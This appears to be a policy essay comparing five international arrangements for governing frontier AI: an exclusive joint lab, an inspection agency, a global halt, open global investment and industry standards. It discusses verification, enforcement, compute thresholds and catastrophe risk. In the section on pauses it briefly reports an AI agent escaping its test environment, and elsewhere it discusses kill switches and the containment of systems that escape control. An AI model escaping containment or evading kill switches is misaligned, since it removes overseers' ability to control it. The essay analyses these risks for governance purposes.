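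Forethought wants the lab to be secure enough to resist theft even by states. Hendrycks and colleagues think that protection at that level could take years and make rivals more likely to attack. They would keep data centres vulnerable but put them far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would instead deter attacks by making the AI industry more resilient. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would combine resilience with mutual restraint and assurances.

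An exclusive lab needs strong security, since anyone who stole its weights would escape its control. But it could still give outsiders less reason to attack. The founders might announce large training runs in advance and let Chinese inspectors confirm that the lab had not secretly begun to automate AI research. Inspections could make it harder to keep the lab's methods secret, but that would be a smaller harm than a war.

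### From a finding to a response

Nobody knows how long governments would take to agree on a response once they had evidence of a breach. The founders could test this with an exercise for serving officials from the nine countries and several outsiders. Everyone would receive the same file on a suspected data centre, with new evidence each day. The organisers would record when each government accepted the finding, which penalties it would support and how long it took to decide. They should run the exercise with Brazil, China and the United States in turn as the accused. If officials needed much stronger evidence against the United States than against Brazil, the lab would need independent judges and automatic penalties.

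Each government could also measure how quickly it could carry out a penalty. Its lawyers would draft the orders, and its officials would time each step needed to stop a chip shipment or close an account with the lab. If those steps took 60 days, a government facing a 100-day training run would have only 40 days to detect the run, decide on a penalty and wait for it to work.

Engineers could measure the effects of sabotage by testing it on their own computers. One team would train a model whose design is already public while another tried to damage the run without being noticed. They would count the days lost and how often the first team mistook sabotage for an ordinary fault. The results would help governments judge whether sabotage could cause a long enough delay, and would help the joint lab protect itself. They would also help attackers, so governments would probably keep the details secret.

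The American limits of November 2026 on renting chips to Chinese companies offer a natural experiment in chip controls. Researchers could track the gap between Chinese and American models over the next two years, and how many chips Chinese companies can still obtain. If chips became scarcer and the gap grew well beyond three months, the threat of a ban would be a stronger deterrent. If the gap stayed the same, an exclusive lab would need some other way to slow a rival.

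The hardest thing to test is whether a nuclear-armed state would recognise a limited attack as limited. Groups of retired American and Chinese officials could play out a crisis in which one side sabotages the other's data centre and explains exactly what the other must do to end the attacks. Only half of the groups would have a working emergency channel. The organisers would compare how often the victim negotiated, retaliated in kind or escalated. Retired officials in an exercise would be calmer than a government under attack, so if many of them escalated, no lab should include sabotage among its penalties.

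## Whether other arrangements avoid these problems

Most of the difficulty comes from the ban. The European Future AI Initiative is a joint lab with no ban, and its members need little more than honest accounts. The treaty by Scher and colleagues would impose a ban without creating a joint lab, and its parties would still have to inspect data centres, search for hidden chips and respond to cheating.

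An exclusive lab adds two problems that a halt for everyone would not have. First, the lab's host could seize the new model, or spies could steal it. Second, the states that wrote the rule against developing such models would be exempt from it.

### What a lab adds to a ban

Under a ban alone, governments give up frontier AI and get mainly safety in return, although Scher and colleagues would also offer security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A joint lab could also reward compliance with better models, profits and votes, which would make breaking away less attractive.

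A joint lab can also keep its members ahead of a secret programme, which would have no competition under a halt. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might have to weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves. Leaders whose lab was already ahead would have less reason to panic. On Gan's assumptions, keeping that lead would take very little of the lab's computing power, leaving the rest for safety research or medicine.

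Safety researchers would also benefit, since they could study more capable models than a halt would allow. This advantage is the hardest to weigh, because those models are also the danger the ban is meant to prevent.

### An inspection agency

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) starts from national regulation. A company would notify its government before a training run above a threshold, and later submit the model to independent tests. In time, the company might also need approval to begin the run. An International AI Agency would check that each country enforced such rules, and would promote research and share the benefits of AI. Only countries that met its standards could import the most advanced chips.

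Under this scheme, anyone could build a frontier model that regulators considered safe enough. A company that expects to get permission has little reason to hide its training runs, so inspectors would probably face fewer secret runs than under a ban. But regulators would have to judge whether a declared run was safe, which is much harder than measuring its size.

A common licence could also reduce the pressure to race, as a monopoly would. If every company's models must pass the same tests before it can proceed, none loses its place by waiting. This works only if the rules cover every serious competitor.

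The agency's main leverage would be the supply of chips. Many steps in that supply chain depend on one to three companies, whereas Belfield counts 6 to 59 manufacturers for each nuclear-related good subject to export controls. The agency would have less leverage over China, which makes some of its own AI chips.

The compute threshold is another weakness. Belfield takes 10^26 FLOP as the current standard and expects it to rise so that the rules cover only a few frontier systems. But if algorithms keep improving, a company could soon train an equally capable model below the threshold without telling anyone. Belfield acknowledges that significant improvements in algorithms would make the plan much less attractive.

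Governments have accepted inspection in place of international ownership before. The Baruch Plan, which proposed international ownership of dangerous nuclear activities, failed, but in 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects facilities that states continue to own. The full system of nuclear inspections then took decades to build.

### A halt with no exempt lab

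Scher and colleagues considered and rejected a joint project because they think nobody, including regulators and international bodies, yet knows how to align advanced AI with human values. They would let people keep using existing models but stop the development of more capable ones, possibly for decades. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, also calls for a prohibition, and wants governments to act without waiting for another warning. Miotti co-wrote the 2023 proposal for MAGIC, which would have exempted one lab from a global moratorium.

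A long halt would also need limits on research into algorithms. Scher and colleagues assume that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. Over ten years, that would divide it by 3^10, or about 59,000. A model that needs 10^24 FLOP to train today would then need 1.7 × 10^19, which a single H100 could perform in about half a day. Inspectors could not find every such chip, so the halt would last only if algorithms stopped improving.

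They believe that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to stop. Inspectors would interview some of them. They would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since a new method would be evidence of forbidden research. These inspections would be intrusive, but an exclusive lab would keep discovering better algorithms, and each one that leaked would make the ban on everyone else harder to enforce.

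The halt treats countries more equally than an exclusive lab would, but it requires more from the strongest. The United States would give up its lead, and companies would lose much of what their investors paid for. A halt by the United States and China alone would gain only a couple of years before another country caught up, according to Scher and colleagues, so nearly every capable state would eventually have to take part. They say the political will for this does not exist and suggest building up to it in stages.

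The proposed halt might still end with something like a joint lab. The possible conditions for lifting it include a globally monitored development project that proceeds with due caution, along with years of success in alignment research. The disagreement with supporters of a joint lab is therefore partly about whether the lab should come before or after that research.

### Private companies with owners everywhere

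Bostrom would leave AI development to one or more companies and encourage people and governments worldwide to buy their shares. Anyone could buy shares with one vote each, while the company could reserve shares with 10 or 1,000 votes for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. The host government would regulate the company but promise not to nationalise it, tax it punitively or make foreigners sell their shares.

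This "open global investment" model relies on property law, which courts and investors already understand, and on self-interest. If influential Americans owned shares, they would have a reason to oppose a seizure of the company by their own government. Bostrom also suggests that foreign governments could hold keys to the company's data centres, which would stop running unless enough of those governments kept sending signed messages. If there were nine governments and at least four had to send messages, at least six would have to stay silent to stop the data centres. As with Forethought's kill switches, the host might copy the AI model before the shutdown.

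Bostrom argues that open investment would be fairer than an American national project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. World share ownership scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's population, would score 0.96. By the same method, a lab owned equally by the citizens of Forethought's nine founders, about 9% of the world's population, would score 0.91. Open investment therefore looks fairer than a national project, but not clearly fairer than an allied lab. The company's home country would also collect most of the tax on its profits.

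If the model includes several companies, anyone may build AI, so there is no need to search for hidden data centres, but the race continues. If it includes only one, the United States could license that developer alone and press other countries to ban their own developers. This arrangement would differ from an exclusive joint lab only in ownership, and would need the same inspections. Bostrom points out that a joint lab would also need a separate agreement to stop its rivals, and that states willing to sign one for a lab might also sign one for a company. They might not, because a government may find it easier to give up its own programme for an international organisation than for a foreign firm.

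### Standards among existing developers

OpenAI's proposals would change the least. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) promised that OpenAI would work on voluntary industry standards, support binding American law and push for international agreement on when development should slow or stop. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* also proposed common measurements and rules for reporting incidents. *OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants AI safety institutes around the world to help set these standards.

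In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen if it were breached. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

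OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of a text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's scores as logarithms, about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from 2.7 to 2.1, so negotiators would have to set a limit very precisely.

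A perplexity limit does not go out of date the way a FLOP limit does, because the score improves when a better training method produces a better model with the same computation. But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objects that each company tests its models on its own private code, so the scores cannot be compared. He also warns that limiting this early stage of training would lead developers to do more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, both scored near 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability.

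A neutral body could solve the first problem by testing every model on the same secret text. It would have to score them per character, because companies split text into fragments differently. The second problem would remain, so the body would also need to test what finished models can do. Kaplan suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are already planning a standards body. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body is modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that it is expected to launch by early 2027, without government oversight. FINRA can expel a broker from most of the business only because American law requires membership. Without a similar law,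 an AI company could simply leave the standards body.

### The same questions for all five

| Arrangement | What must inspectors verify? | Who must accept it? | What must somebody enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive joint lab | No forbidden runs elsewhere, and no seizure, theft or hidden loyalty inside the lab | The founders, China, and outsiders without a vote | A ban on others, and limits on the host |
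| Inspection agency | Companies declare large runs and meet safety rules | States with AI companies or chip factories, and chip importers | Licences, by denying chips |
| Halt without a lab | No large runs, hidden clusters or forbidden research anywhere | The United States and China, then nearly every capable state | A ban on everyone, including the strongest |
| Open global investment | The host respects foreign owners; with one company, also no rival projects | The host, companies and investors; with one company, also rival states | Property rights against the host; with one company, also a ban on rivals |
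| Shared standards | Comparable test scores, working safeguards and honest incident reports | A few companies at first, then governments | Nothing definite yet |

The arrangements that need the fewest parties to agree also do the least to stop a race. Three companies could adopt common standards within months, but a Chinese developer would have no duty to follow them. An inspection agency would need more governments to join, though it would require much less of each than a halt or an exclusive lab. Of the five arrangements, only the agency would bind every country's developers without closing them down or favoring one over the others.

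Only the exclusive lab and the single-company version of open investment combine a ban on others with a model that one government might seize. The halt avoids that combination, but its inspectors would have to look for much smaller sites and also police research.

### Whether an exempt lab defeats the purpose of the ban

Critics of MAGIC argue that nobody should be exempt from the limit. If the limit is so low that exceeding it is certainly safe, countries will want to exceed it for their own important projects. If it is high enough that exceeding it might be catastrophic, a joint lab should no more be allowed to exceed it than OpenAI or an army, because a system that escapes control is equally dangerous whoever built it. They also argue that an absolute limit is easier to justify to the countries that have to obey it.

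Supporters can reply that the danger depends on how carefully people work. Only two laboratories in the world, one American and one Russian, have international permission to keep live smallpox virus, and few people think this gives every university a right to keep it too. But accidents still happen even though virologists know a lot about containing viruses. In 1978, smallpox killed a photographer who worked above a virus laboratory in Birmingham. AI researchers have much less experience of containing anything like superintelligence.

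A monopoly would at least make it easier to pause for months or years, though that may still be too short if alignment takes decades. Companies with close rivals already manage short delays. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from its test environment. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed a training run by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

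The lab could use its early models to speed up that research. Scher and colleagues doubt this would work, because models weak enough to be safe may not solve the hardest problems, while more capable ones may be impossible to trust. A monopolist also might not choose to go slowly. The lab Forethought proposes would deliberately train larger models than developers would otherwise build, and its investors would expect a return.

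A simple calculation shows what supporters need to prove. Let r_L be the chance that the lab causes a catastrophe while its agreement lasts, and r_R the chance of one in the race that follows if an agreement collapses. Let f_L and f_H be the chances that the lab's agreement and the halt collapse. If a halt that lasts is completely safe, the lab is safer than the halt only if

(1 − f_L) × r_L + f_L × r_R < f_H × r_R.

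Suppose r_R is 40%, and the halt has a 50% chance of collapsing while the lab's agreement has a 25% chance. The lab is then safer than the halt if its own risk is below about 13%. But if both agreements are equally likely to collapse, the halt is safer unless the lab's own risk is zero. Supporters of the lab must therefore show both that a monopolist can go slowly and that having a lab makes the agreement more likely to last.

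Sharing the lab's benefits might do that, while a theft, a takeover by the host or outsiders' resentment might do the opposite. The calculation also leaves out what people lose by waiting for medicines and other benefits of advanced AI. Someone who weighs these losses heavily might accept some extra risk, but Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable.

### Whether the campaign for a lab is a distraction

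Some advocates of an inspection agency think proposals for a "CERN for AI" waste effort. They believe any lab governments might really build would only try to catch up with the leading companies, and that a lab to replace those companies is politically unrealistic. They also argue that safety lacks enforcement more than it lacks research. They want governments to agree first on which kinds of AI to prohibit, then create an agency to check compliance.

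The European Future AI Initiative is evidence for the first part of this argument. It does not limit anyone's AI development and is too small to overtake the leading companies, so it is not progress towards an international limit.

The evidence that labs crowd out agencies is weaker. Finland, Germany and the Netherlands backed the September 2026 call to explore an international institution for frontier AI, and all three joined the European lab in December. Belfield proposes both an inspection agency and an allied project to build frontier AI, and sees access to chips as an incentive for countries to join either. Still, ministers have limited time, and founding a lab gives them something to announce even if talks on inspections fail.

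An exclusive lab would need inspectors to enforce its ban, and inspectors would be useful even if nobody ever built the lab. A government that wants one therefore has good reason to campaign for the inspection agency first.

### The comparison nobody has made

Forethought compared its proposed lab with an American project, regulated companies and a United Nations project. Bostrom compared open investment with national and international projects, but left a comprehensive comparison to others. Scher and colleagues explained why they think less burdensome plans would fail. The proposals rest on different assumptions about how hard alignment is, how much a state could hide and what governments would accept, so their conclusions can't be compared directly.

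A fair comparison would test all five arrangements in the same scenarios. Researchers could choose a low and a high value for the number of hidden chips, the pace of algorithmic progress and the time needed to solve alignment. Combining these values gives eight scenarios, or 40 cases across the five arrangements. Supporters of each arrangement would write the best version of it they could, and other teams would play a host government, a rival state and a company trying to get around it.

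The organisers would record how long each arrangement lasted, who had the most capable model when it failed, and what each country had gained by then. They should repeat the cases with different players, since one clever negotiator could change a result. The most useful finding would be which assumptions change the ranking of the arrangements. If the halt did best whenever alignment took decades, and the lab did best only when secret programmes could survive for years, governments would know to improve their estimates of both durations before choosing between the halt and the lab.
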